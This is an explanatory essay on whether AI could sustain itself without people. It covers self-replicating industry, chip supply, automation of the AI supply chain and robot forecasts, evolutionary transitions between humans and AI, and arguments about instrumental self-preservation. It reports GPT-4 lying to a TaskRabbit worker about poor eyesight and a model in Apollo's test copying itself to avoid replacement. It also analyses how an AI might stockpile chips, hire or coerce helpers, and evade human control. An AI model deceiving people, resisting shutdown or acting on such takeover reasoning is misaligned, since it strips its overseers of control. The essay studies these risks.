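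Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a spacecraft that would mine asteroids and print metal parts for new probes. It would make about 70% of each copy by mass. The first probe would carry the remaining parts from Earth: computers, chips, sensors, radios, solar cells, wiring and some optical parts. Replication would end when these ran out.

The 70% figure makes the design look more self-sufficient than it is. The probe would make 47 kg of its 70 kg and import the other 23 kg. But an ordinary probe without mining or manufacturing equipment would weigh only 25 kg, including the same 23 kg of imported parts. So about 45 of the 47 kg would be equipment for making probes, and the probe could make only 2 kg, or 8%, of the part that explores space. The calculation also appears to count the mining and printing equipment as made entirely by the probe, although that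 equipment's circuitry comes from Earth.

Borgue and Hein estimate that a partly self-replicating probe would become cheaper to launch than ordinary ones after about 17 replications, or after only four if it could make 90% of its own mass. They note that going from 80% to 90% saves less than going from 70% to 75%, because the parts that are hardest to make, such as microchips, tend to be light. Supplying those parts from Earth therefore adds little to launch costs, but it also means that a probe can make nearly all of its own mass without making any chips.

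### How imports limit growth

Suppose an automated industry has 10,000 tonnes of machines and makes 99% of each new machine by mass. Every tonne it imports then supports 100 tonnes of machines. If c is closure by mass, the most it can build is

new machines per year = imports per year / (1 − c)

With 100 tonnes of imports, the industry can build 10,000 tonnes of machines in a year, doubling its size. To keep doubling every year, it needs 200 tonnes of imports in the second year, 400 in the third and 51,200 in the tenth. After ten years it would have 10.24 million tonnes of machines, compared with 110,000 tonnes if imports stayed at 100 tonnes a year.

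Wear lowers that total. If 10% of the machines wear out each year and imports stay at 100 tonnes, the industry stops growing at 100,000 tonnes, because every new machine replaces an old one. Turyshev finds a similar ceiling for settlements. When equipment wears out, a settlement supplied with 3,000 tonnes a year takes about 13 years to reach its planned size instead of 9, and one supplied with 1,000 tonnes a year never reaches it.

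If imports stop, the industry cannot complete any new machines, even though it makes 99% of each one. The existing machines keep working, but if 10% are lost each year, half are gone after about six and a half years. The industry could slow the decline by reusing chips from machines with broken motors or frames. With 99.9% closure, each imported tonne would support ten times as many machines, but a halt in imports would have the same effect.

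*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that robots could earn enough in six months to pay for doubling their number, if their owners reinvested all the income. But growth would also be limited by how fast factories could build the robots and get any parts made elsewhere. Little evidence exists on how quickly robots would build robots. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models robots' production of other robots separately from manufacturing that people organise, and describes the dependence of that production on the number of existing robots as "presently unmeasured".

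### Stockpiled chips

An industry that expected a halt could store chips in advance. For a steady rate of use, Turyshev gives the time until a stock runs out as

endurance = usable stock / net amount used per year

The item that runs out first sets the limit for the whole system. If chips and the other electronics are the only imports in the example, and they keep well in storage, the stockpile would last this long:

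| Stockpile | Replacing worn machines only | Adding 10,000 tonnes a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| 1,000 tonnes | 100 years | 10 years | 3.5 years |
| 10,000 tonnes | 1,000 years | 100 years | 6.7 years |

The last two columns leave out replacements. An industry that only maintains its 10,000 tonnes of machines uses 10 tonnes of imports a year, so a modest stockpile lasts a long time. An industry that keeps doubling in size soon exhausts almost any stockpile, and storing ten times as many chips delays this by only a few years.

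The delay matters most if the industry can use it to learn to make chips. Turyshev's rule for settlements is that a repair must be finished before the stores run out. If building a complete chip industry took ten years, about as long as the latest EUV machines took to develop, a stockpile of 100 tonnes would be enough for an industry that had stopped growing, but one that doubled every year would need about 102,000 tonnes. An AI running the industry would therefore have good reason to stop expanding until it could make its own chips.

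People would first have to make the stockpile of processors. If each weighs 100 grams, a 100-tonne stockpile would hold a million of them, and their owners would lose money by leaving them in a warehouse. But chips already in use could serve the same purpose, since an AI could move them from less important work. Controlling the supply of new chips could halt an automated industry's growth within a year or so, but might take decades to shut the industry down.

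### Whether simpler chips would help

Borgue and Hein's probe would not make its own electronics, partly because the printers that can make them weigh more than 100 kg each, more than the probe itself. NASA's team suggested building a self-reproducing system from parts of very limited complexity. How far an industry could simplify its chips would depend on how much performance it could give up.

NASA's seven-tonne plant would have made chips like those of about 1980. Intel's 8086 processor, from 1978, had about 29,000 transistors, while Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion. A chip like the 8086 could control a pump or a robot's joint. But one B200 has as many transistors as about 7 million of them, and even together they would run a large model far too slowly to be useful.

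Less drastic compromises look more promising. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, without EUV machines. According to figures Goedecke cites, five A100s do the work of one B100 but together draw two and a half times as much power. An industry could therefore do without EUV machines, the most difficult machines in the supply chain, if it had enough electricity and could make five times as many chips. It would still need pure silicon, less advanced lithography machines, fast memory and most of the other things needed to make a modern chip.

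The industry could also make simple chips for motors and sensors and import only the processors that run AI. If simple electronics were nine tenths of the imported mass in the example, closure would rise from 99% to 99.9%, and a stockpile of the remaining parts would last ten times as long at the same rate of building. The industry would be more durable but still not independent.

### One factory or a whole economy

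No animal makes everything it needs. People, for example, can't make vitamin C and have to get it from food. The term "vitamin parts" comes from this idea. Likewise, a chip factory doesn't have to make mining trucks if another factory in the same economy does.

NASA's study describes an industrialised nation as a self-replicating "organism" of people and machines. Freitas and Zachary similarly wrote that "manned machine economies can also self-replicate". If people count as part of the system, the world economy already has full material closure, because it makes all its own chips and machine tools, including the machines used in chip factories.

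The space designs therefore face a harder test than an AI on Earth would. A lunar seed has to fit all of industry into 100 tonnes and start with only soil and sunlight. An AI on Earth could use existing mines, power stations and factories, provided it controlled them and could do the work that people now do in them. It lacks mainly labour and information closure, in NASA's sense.

The size of the economy still matters because no single country makes everything that advanced chips require. An AI that controlled only one country's industry would have to import what that country didn't make or develop replacements. Turyshev notes that a network of settlements can pool its production and reserves, but the network as a whole must still have enough of every essential item.

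A small automated economy would be easier for an AI to run without people, and perhaps easier to hide or defend, but it would lack more of what it needs. A worldwide one would have most of the materials it needs, but the AI would have to replace people in many more jobs and keep trade moving between regions. NASA's team wrote that the smallest self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown", and nobody has built one since.

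The arithmetic for imports applies to labour too. If machines did 99% of the work in every factory but only people could align the mirrors in a lithography machine, production of new lithography machines would end when those people stopped working.

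## How far automation has replaced people in making and running AI hardware

Nobody has counted the people whose work AI depends on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, guess that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do, would like somebody to go through the whole supply chain, record what people and robots each do, and track how the number of people changes. Until then, the evidence has to come from separate industries, and it is much better for software than for factories.

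### Writing software and running experiments

METR measures AI's progress at software work by its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long an expert takes over each task, then fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

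chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where t is the expert's time, h is the time horizon and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours has a 96% chance of completing a one-hour task and an 80% chance of completing one of about seven hours.

The best public models now have time horizons of roughly 27 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to that length in November, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's earlier results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The trend is more trustworthy than any single figure, because the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while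 a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models were "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year earlier were clearly below it.

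The agents are also less reliable at the work that AI companies give them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's November figures, in which agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's internal results with extrapolations from METR's data. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI measured. Naam also discussed the objections that some of the real tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI.

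An agent that fails half the time can still do a lot of work if somebody checks the results. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported OpenAI's September estimate that its agents did three days' work for every day of work by its researchers. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its target for an automated researcher is March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

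METR has also estimated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up is probably due to AI. The estimate is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

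### Designing and making chips

Chip designers handed most of the detailed work to software long before today's AI. A person placing one transistor a second would need about 6,600 years to lay out Nvidia's B200. Machine learning has since taken over some further steps. Google has used AlphaChip to arrange blocks of circuitry on several generations of its accelerators, although other specialists dispute how much it improves on existing design software. In 2025 another Google system, AlphaEvolve, proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and the company's engineers checked the change and adopted it for a forthcoming accelerator. Each system handles only a small part of chip design. Engineers still decide what a chip is for and make sure the design works before anyone pays to manufacture it.

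In an advanced wafer factory, vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software decides where each box goes. Factories have worked this way for about two decades, yet TSMC still employs tens of thousands of technicians and engineers. Lee suspects that chipmakers have already automated most routine tasks and need people mainly because machines break down or need unusual settings. If he is right, the remaining jobs will be harder to automate than those already automated.

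### Assembling servers and robots

People still do much of the work of putting servers together, especially fitting cables and cooling pipes. In 2025 Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, announced plans to use humanoid robots at a factory in Houston. Foxconn could meet that target even if the robots did only one or two jobs on the line and people did the rest.

Agility makes humanoid robots at RoboFab, a factory in the United States. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated in April that the factory made between 150 and 500 robots a year, at most 5% of its target of 10,000. The planned staff was 500, so even at full output the factory would need one worker for every 20 robots it made each year. It is therefore still far from having robots do the building.

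Most humanoids on sale can't do much useful work either. Denain and Rivière say that customers mainly buy them for research and marketing. Lee points out that a simpler robot bolted to the floor can often do 90% of a job more cheaply, if a person puts a box of parts beside it. A factory that works like this can keep expanding and still need a person to supply the parts.

### Data centres, power stations and mines

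In 2018 Microsoft tested a small data centre that nobody could enter, sealing 864 servers in a steel cylinder filled with nitrogen and lowering it to the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland. The servers ran for two years without a repair visit and failed about an eighth as often as a comparison group on land. Failed servers stayed out of use, and a cable from the shore supplied the electricity. The experiment shows that a data centre can run for years without repair, but it did not test whether machines can do the repairs. On land, technicians still replace faulty parts, and electricians and pipefitters fit out new buildings.

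Many hydroelectric stations, wind farms and solar farms generate electricity with nobody on site most of the time. Operators watch them from distant control rooms and send a crew when something breaks. Nuclear stations, by contrast, usually employ hundreds of people each.

In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto has used driverless lorries for more than a decade. Driverless trains carry its iron ore to the coast while staff monitor them from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Both operate routinely and on a very large scale, but people still plan the mine, handle the explosives and maintain the lorries and trains. Small mines have less to gain from such a system.

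The work people still do in these industries is mostly irregular and spread over a huge area. Lee mentions climbing telephone poles and crawling through narrow spaces to connect fibres. If AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, he says, somebody has to be at that mine to do what the machines there cannot. He therefore doubts Cotra's suggestion that a few thousand people might one day be enough to support millions of robots.

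### How quickly people could build robots

Robots could in principle take over these jobs too, and forecasts of when they will do so depend partly on how fast factories can make them. Denain and Rivière give these estimates for 2025:

| Type of robot | Number made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
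| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The figure for humanoids is the most striking but also the least reliable, because a few thousand robots are easier to double than a few million. The number of robotic arms, which already do a lot of factory work, is growing much more slowly.

Demand for robots would jump if they became able to do most manual jobs. To estimate the effect, Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production. American output of fighter planes, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before demand from the Second World War arrived and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. They also worked out which parts would run short. A humanoid needs a reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's speed into force, at each major joint. Current world output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry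 used reducers.

If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. A robot that works around the clock works as many hours as 4.4 full-time employees, so 10 million robots could supply the hours of 44 million people, roughly the workforce that Cotra and Lee think AI needs. This assumes that the robots have the right skills, are in the right places and rarely break down, and Lee doubts all three. If each robot needed a week of repairs after every week of work, the figure would fall to 22 million, before subtracting the labour needed for the repairs.

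### Forecasts of robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière leave out the most discussed possibility, that robots will build the factories that make more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought described it in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expected AI first to direct human workers, then to run factories staffed by robots, and eventually to use nanotechnology. They thought the robot economy might at first double about once a year in the second stage, then grow faster.

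The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has put similar growth into its scenarios. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, expects superintelligent AI to lack ways to act on the physical world and to invest heavily in robotics. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he imagined converting all the world's car factories to make robots and creating a robot economy within months. The group's *AI 2040*, published in 2026, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Even in this slower scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

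In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, mainly because of METR's findings at Anthropic. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than the world's best human researchers. Such a system would still run on chips that people make. If the forecast is right, there could be years when AI has the skills to do nearly everything but too few machines to do it with.

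Cotra and Lee disagree about how long that period would last. Cotra thinks that within ten years AI will more likely than not be able to maintain and expand itself without any human labour. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance it will never happen.

### How to calculate a doubling time

The simplest calculation compares a robot's price with the value of its work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it would do $262,800 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The number of robots would not necessarily double that fast, because making and running more of them would also require factories, mines and power stations, which take much more equipment than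 the robots themselves. Robots would also take longer to pay for themselves if they became common enough to push the price of labour below $30 an hour.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, therefore uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. Von Neumann also worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy described in this way can grow. For an economy that makes only one kind of product, "equipment", the rule is short. Everything it makes either gets used up in production, replaces worn equipment or adds to the stock:

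1 = a + (g + d) × b

Here a is the share of output used up as materials, parts and energy, b is the equipment needed for each unit of yearly output, d is the share of equipment that wears out each year, and g is the growth rate. Rearranging gives

g = (1 − a) / b − d

If a is 0.5, b is 0.56 and d is 0.1, then g is 0.79 a year and the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.79, or about ten and a half months. I chose these numbers for illustration, and they happen to give almost the same rate as Binder's main estimate.

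 That estimate, from *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the first in a series of Binder's posts, is 0.788 a year for an American economy with no human labour and its equipment working at emergency levels. Changing one assumption at a time in the simple version gives these results:

| Change | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Equipment takes six months to build | 0.66 | 13 months |
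| Robots and computers, 5% of the equipment, cost ten times as much | 0.52 | 16 months |
| Equipment takes two years to build | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Equipment works half as many hours | 0.35 | 24 months |

The price of robots matters relatively little, because robots are a small part of what the economy has to build. The result is most sensitive to b, the amount of equipment behind each unit of output, and therefore to how many hours a day the machines run. If they run half as long, b doubles, but in this example they wear out just as fast.

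Every row also assumes that no job needs a person. Binder's calculation shows how fast an economy could grow under that assumption, but it isn't evidence that the assumption will come true.

### Lead times, chips and energy

Economists who doubt these forecasts often point to the years it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports this objection along with two others, that energy and chips are in limited supply and that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10% a year. Binder replies that past economies could not manufacture workers, so new factories would have stood empty.

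Binder also includes building times in his model. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so on average they sit unused for about half the building time. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which implies an average delay of less than three months. With realistic delays, he finds that the economy still doubles in well under two years. Denain and Rivière think a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China, but two years or more in most Western countries.

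Today's economy could not grow at that speed immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the changeover. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, and electricity generation about four. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds that energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. At today's costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Energy limits therefore make the forecast growth considerably slower but do not rule it out.

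Chips are a more serious difficulty for AI in particular. A reader of Binder's first post suggested that doubling the production of advanced chips every year might be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that chips are a small part of all the equipment and that an economy can make up for long lead times by building more capacity in advance. But he had not investigated in detail, and he accepted that the problem might not show in the tables because they group chips into a larger industry. The tables are also in dollars, and a cheap item can hold up production if only one company makes it. Carl Zeiss SMT's mirrors would hardly show in a national total, yet ASML cannot ship its EUV machines without them. Another reader thought older kinds of chip would be much easier to scale up, which would help if they were good enough for the robots.

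### Unwritten knowledge

Lee imagines that everybody in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra replies that companies could train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still at work, since automating their jobs would be profitable. Or AI might become good enough at learning that it could start out doing the job badly and improve by trial and error. Lee is less sure about the profits, because he does not know whether labor limits a chip factory's output. Cotra thinks the larger gain would come from opening more factories, which companies have trouble staffing with trained workers.

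Trial and error in a chip factory would be slow however clever the AI was, because a wafer takes roughly three months to go through all the steps. Twenty attempts, each depending on the finished chips from the last, would take about five years. Engineers shorten this by testing wafers partway through and running many experiments at once, and AI could do the same. But it would learn much faster from people who already knew the answers, so it could acquire their knowledge most easily before it had to work without them.

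### The last tasks and the law

Binder accepts that a few tasks may be hard to automate. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone displaced from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. If production doubled every year, that would take a little over four years, and AI would probably learn to do the remaining tasks in that time.

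This is a good answer to economists who think the last tasks left to people would prevent rapid growth. It assumes that people can learn the work and move to where it is, which may be difficult if the task is repairing lithography machines. It also doesn't show that AI would be independent, because an economy that had grown 20-fold and still needed people for one task in 20 would stop if they all refused to do it.

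Governments could also ban or slow the building of automated factories. Binder thinks they would struggle to stop it altogether, because any country that allowed the robots would become much richer and militarily stronger than those that did not. Factories can move across borders fairly easily, but the supply of advanced chips is more concentrated, and export licences already affect who can buy ASML's machines. A few governments acting together could therefore restrict an automated economy for as long as it needed those machines.

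### Paying and managing people

AI could also get physical work done by paying people instead of using robots. Davidson and Hadshar put this stage first because human bodies already exist in large numbers. Cotra describes workers who wear cameras on their heads and take instructions from AI through earpieces, without needing to understand the job. Lee thinks such a society would be possible at least a decade before robots could do everything, but doubts that people would put up with it.

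Taxi and delivery apps already tell drivers where to go next, and many drivers rarely deal with a human manager, though people still set the apps' goals. AI models have done the hiring only in small experiments. In 2023, testers had GPT-4 ask a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The model told the worker that it had poor eyesight, and the worker helped, but a tester had to operate the website. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, where it could pay people by the hour to restock the shelves. The shop lost money.

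AI agents could hire people to get past some obstacles that have stopped them so far. A paid helper could quickly pass the identity check that every model failed in AISI's tests. A person or company could also sign the contracts that an AI cannot.

Money would limit how many people an AI could hire. At $30 an hour, a thousand full-time workers would cost about $60 million a year, which a successful criminal operation might afford. Ten million would cost about $600 billion. But an AI with an income would not have to employ everyone it depended on, because the price of a server already covers the wages of the miners, lorry drivers and chip engineers who helped produce it.

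### Dependence and control

Richards and colleagues expected AI to want to preserve people because it needs them, and Fix expected people to be able to shut AI down. For now, both are right that AI needs a very large number of people. If those people all stopped work, the data centres would fail within weeks, however skilled AI was with software.

To use that power, people would have to act before the AI found others to replace them. The fewer people the AI needs, the easier it is to find replacements. Cotra thinks it matters greatly whether the AI needs a million people or a thousand, because it might find a thousand who were willing to help or whom it could force. Coercing tens of millions in secret would be almost impossible.

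Workers might not need to be coerced, though, because most people in the supply chain do not know which computers their chips will end up in and would keep doing their jobs for their usual wages. Those who found out could not easily withdraw their work from one AI alone. A strike at a power station would also cut off hospitals and homes, and people would soon want the electricity back.

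## Whether AI could be a force without evolving on its own

AI could also shape people's future without evolving independently. People and AI might become so closely linked that natural selection acts on the two together. Or, without any evolution, an AI might do great harm while pursuing a goal that came from its training or instructions.

### How separate organisms become one

Biologists call the first kind of change an evolutionary transition in individuality. Things that used to reproduce separately become parts of something that reproduces as a whole, as when single cells gave rise to animals. The transition is "fraternal" if the parts are relatives, like the cells of an animal, and "egalitarian" if they are unrelated, although the partners may end up far from equal.

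The mitochondrion is the best-known egalitarian case. Its bacterial ancestor joined an archaeon, a very different kind of microbe. A bacterium that multiplied too fast might have gained for a while by harming its host. But once the bacteria passed only from a cell to its daughters, those that killed their cell died with it. The mitochondrion has since lost most of its genes, and the nucleus controls it.

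The combined cell counts as a new individual because it meets Lewontin's conditions as a whole. Cells differ, daughter cells inherit their parent's mitochondria along with its nucleus, and some cells leave more daughters than others. Mutual dependence is not enough to make two organisms a single individual. Bees and many flowers depend on each other, but a young bee does not inherit the flowers its mother visited, so selection acts on bees and flowers separately.

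### Heredity imposed from outside

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argued that outside conditions can make a group reproduce before its members have evolved a way to do so. He calls this ecological scaffolding. In his example, bacteria form mats around the reeds in a pond, and the gaps between the reeds keep the mats apart. When one mat sinks, a cell from another may drift to the empty reed and start a new mat like the one it came from. The mats reproduce in this way only because the reeds are spaced apart.

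Rainey's laboratory tried something similar with red and green bacteria, which differed only in the colour of a fluorescent protein. They set up 60 communities in small wells, each with equal numbers of the two colours. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and started two new ones from each survivor, using about 100 cells each time. Green bacteria grew faster and took over when the experimenters chose the survivors at random. When they kept the communities closest to an even mix, the mixture was still there after 35 rounds.

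Selection among communities can therefore overcome selection among the cells inside them. But the experimenters supplied the heredity, and it was imperfect, because a random sample of 100 cells from an even community can contain anywhere from about 40 to 60 green cells. Rainey expects longer selection to favour bacteria that attach to their partners or adjust their growth to them. In computer models, such ties have evolved and kept working after the outside rules ended.

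For people and AI, the scaffold could be a law requiring parents to copy the contents of their AI device onto a device for each child. Rainey suggests that copying from one parent would work best, by analogy with mitochondria, which would compete and harm the offspring if they came from both parents. He also worries that governments or religious groups might alter what parents pass on. A hammer could also be part of such a scheme, since it affects its owner's survival and people improve its design, but it cannot learn from its owner and respond.

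Rainey calls these transitions "imminently realizable". The law would be easy to write, but selection under it would be slow. Suppose that 10% of families have a kind of AI that leads them to have 20% more children than other families, and that their children always inherit it. Those families would make up 41% of the population after ten generations, or 250 to 300 years, by the equation used earlier for bacteria. Developers would replace the underlying models many times in that period, and whatever gave the advantage would have to persist through every replacement. If children chose their own AI instead, the pairing would not be inherited and the advantage would not build up.

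Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg presented the idea to a wider audience in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). A press release about their article, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), lists early signs of the change. AI already influences whom people meet and what jobs they get, people and AI shape each other's behaviour, and people rely on AI for memory and decisions. In the combined individual, people might provide reproduction and energy while AI handled the information. Hochberg thinks this would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost some autonomy in earlier transitions.

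These signs are evidence of influence and dependence, but not of heredity. People have long depended on cooked food, and cooking has changed human teeth and guts, but a person and a stove do not reproduce as a unit.

### Rainey's three cases

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* distinguishes the possibilities more carefully. "Autogenic" means that the new partner comes from within the lineage, as AI comes from people, rather than from outside, as the mitochondrion's ancestor did.

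| Case | Does the AI reproduce? | What selection acts on | New unit of selection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems that developers keep updating | No | People, under changed conditions | No |
| AI lineages that evolve and then form partnerships with people | Yes, independently | People and AI separately, and later perhaps the partnership | Possibly |
| AI that children inherit from their parents | Only as part of a family's inheritance | The human–AI pair | Yes, if children reliably inherit it |

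Today's large language models broadly fit the first case. If an AI dating service changed who had children with whom, it would change human evolution, but only the people would have offspring. Rainey describes a borderline version in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. People's fitness would then depend on that system, but the person and the AI would still not reproduce as a pair.

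The second case could produce a new individual, but only if AI lineages were already evolving independently. Those lineages might also develop interests that conflict with people's. Biological partners can often punish or abandon a partner that cheats, and people and AI would need an equivalent.

The third case is the clearest candidate. Parents already hand down phones, subscriptions and settings, though not reliably enough for a particular AI to stay in a family for generations. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey sets out conditions without predicting that anyone will meet them. Even a pair that met them might not be a single cognitive individual, and *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) asks what further organisation would make it one.

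Rainey also considers businesses, which could change much faster than families. Companies compete, but they do not normally have offspring. If a company's routines, training and decision-making were all in an AI system, somebody could copy the system to another city, where it would hire new staff and run a similar company. Competition could then favour the human–AI companies that left the most copies. If a company opened one copy a year, and each copy did the same, there would be about a thousand companies after ten years.

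Rainey expects these companies to hire and keep people who comply with the AI's decisions. But employees' children would not automatically belong to the company, whereas a mitochondrion's descendants all stay in its cell's line. The company would reproduce its organisation and recruit people as needed. Schönfeldt discusses this possibility in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* and notes that it is still unclear how people and replicating AI lineages could evolve together.

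### Survival as a means to other goals

An AI might resist people without any of this. Russell's remark about fetching coffee sums up an argument with four steps:

1. An AI has a goal and can plan how to achieve it.
2. It can work out that it will probably fail if somebody switches it off.
3. Plans that prevent this therefore look better to it, other things being equal.
4. So it will tend to protect itself, even if nobody gave it survival as a goal.

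The argument depends on the qualification "other things being equal." Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of being switched off before it delivers the coffee, and it can raise its chance of success from 90% to 100% by disabling the switch. If it values only the coffee, it will disable the switch whenever the effort is a smaller loss to it than a tenth of a cup. But if its designers have made it treat interference with the switch as worse than losing the whole cup, it will leave the switch alone. The argument therefore shows what a planner with a badly chosen goal would do. The difficulty for designers is choosing the goal well and being sure the robot has learned it.

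The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton draws a stronger conclusion, that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it has to survive (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*). In a 2025 lecture, he described a chatbot that had copied itself to another server after learning that researchers planned to replace it. He took this to mean that it really did not want to be shut down.

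Transcripts from Apollo Research, which ran a test of this kind, make the behaviour look less spontaneous. The researchers had instructed the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. They had also given it information about the planned shutdown and how it might copy itself. The test is poor evidence of a will to live. It is slightly better evidence for the four steps, because the model copied itself as a means to its stated energy goal, though the researchers had practically shown it how.

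#### Mitchell's objection

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that the argument rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. A person asked for a cup of coffee does not start accumulating the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop them.

That is a good objection to the more extreme versions of the argument. But a person going out for coffee will still look both ways before crossing the road, and would probably object to being locked in. People go no further than that because they care about many things besides coffee and could not take over the world anyway. An AI's restraint would also depend on what else it had learned to care about and what it was able to do. Mitchell herself accepts that AI systems with access to a bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

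#### Boudry's objection

Boudry thinks the word "goal" misleads people. His essay on what AI wants contrasts the narrow targets of digital systems with the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every situation and belong to a coherent self. A chatbot does nothing when nobody is using it. Many AI products also consist of several models that run briefly and separately, so it is unclear what self there would be to preserve. In a blog post about his paper with Friederich, Boudry quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who similarly argues that AI never went through natural selection, so in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled".

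Boudry's main example is the chess programs that overtook grandmasters without becoming harder to control. In his reply to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, he concludes that a desire for survival or dominance doesn't come with greater ability. Somebody has to program that desire, or blind selection has to produce it over thousands of generations.

The chess example supports his argument less well than it seems to. A strong chess program protects its queen. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, came to do this without anyone telling it that queens were valuable, because keeping the queen usually helps to win. This is the kind of subgoal that Russell and Hinton have in mind. The program ignores its off switch because the switch isn't part of the game, whereas an agent that works on real computers can read about its own shutdown and take it into account.

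The AI Futures Project replied differently to similar criticism from Séb Krier of Google. It pointed out that people inside AI companies routinely speak of models' motivations because this helps them predict what the models will do. Boudry answers that this misses Krier's question, which is whether any single AI has goals coherent enough to treat it as one agent. That doubt was reasonable for chatbots, but it is less reassuring for agents that work on one task for days, since they need to keep a goal only for that long.

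#### Di Paolo's objection

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque Foundation for Science, goes further than Boudry. He thinks a system can care about surviving only if it has organisational closure, meaning that its processes produce and maintain one another. In a living cell, the metabolism makes the membrane that holds it together. The cell dies if it can't let food in without its own contents leaking out, so things are good or bad for the cell itself.

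A language model has nothing comparable at stake. Its weights do not decay when it gives a bad answer. Training does change the weights according to how well the model's answers score, so its answers can affect how it changes, but without training it stays the same. Di Paolo imagines a robot whose skills fade without practice but which overheats when it practises. Such a robot might ask whether a job could wait until tomorrow. Survival would come before other people's tasks for such a system, so Di Paolo rejects Hinton's idea that survival could start as a subgoal.

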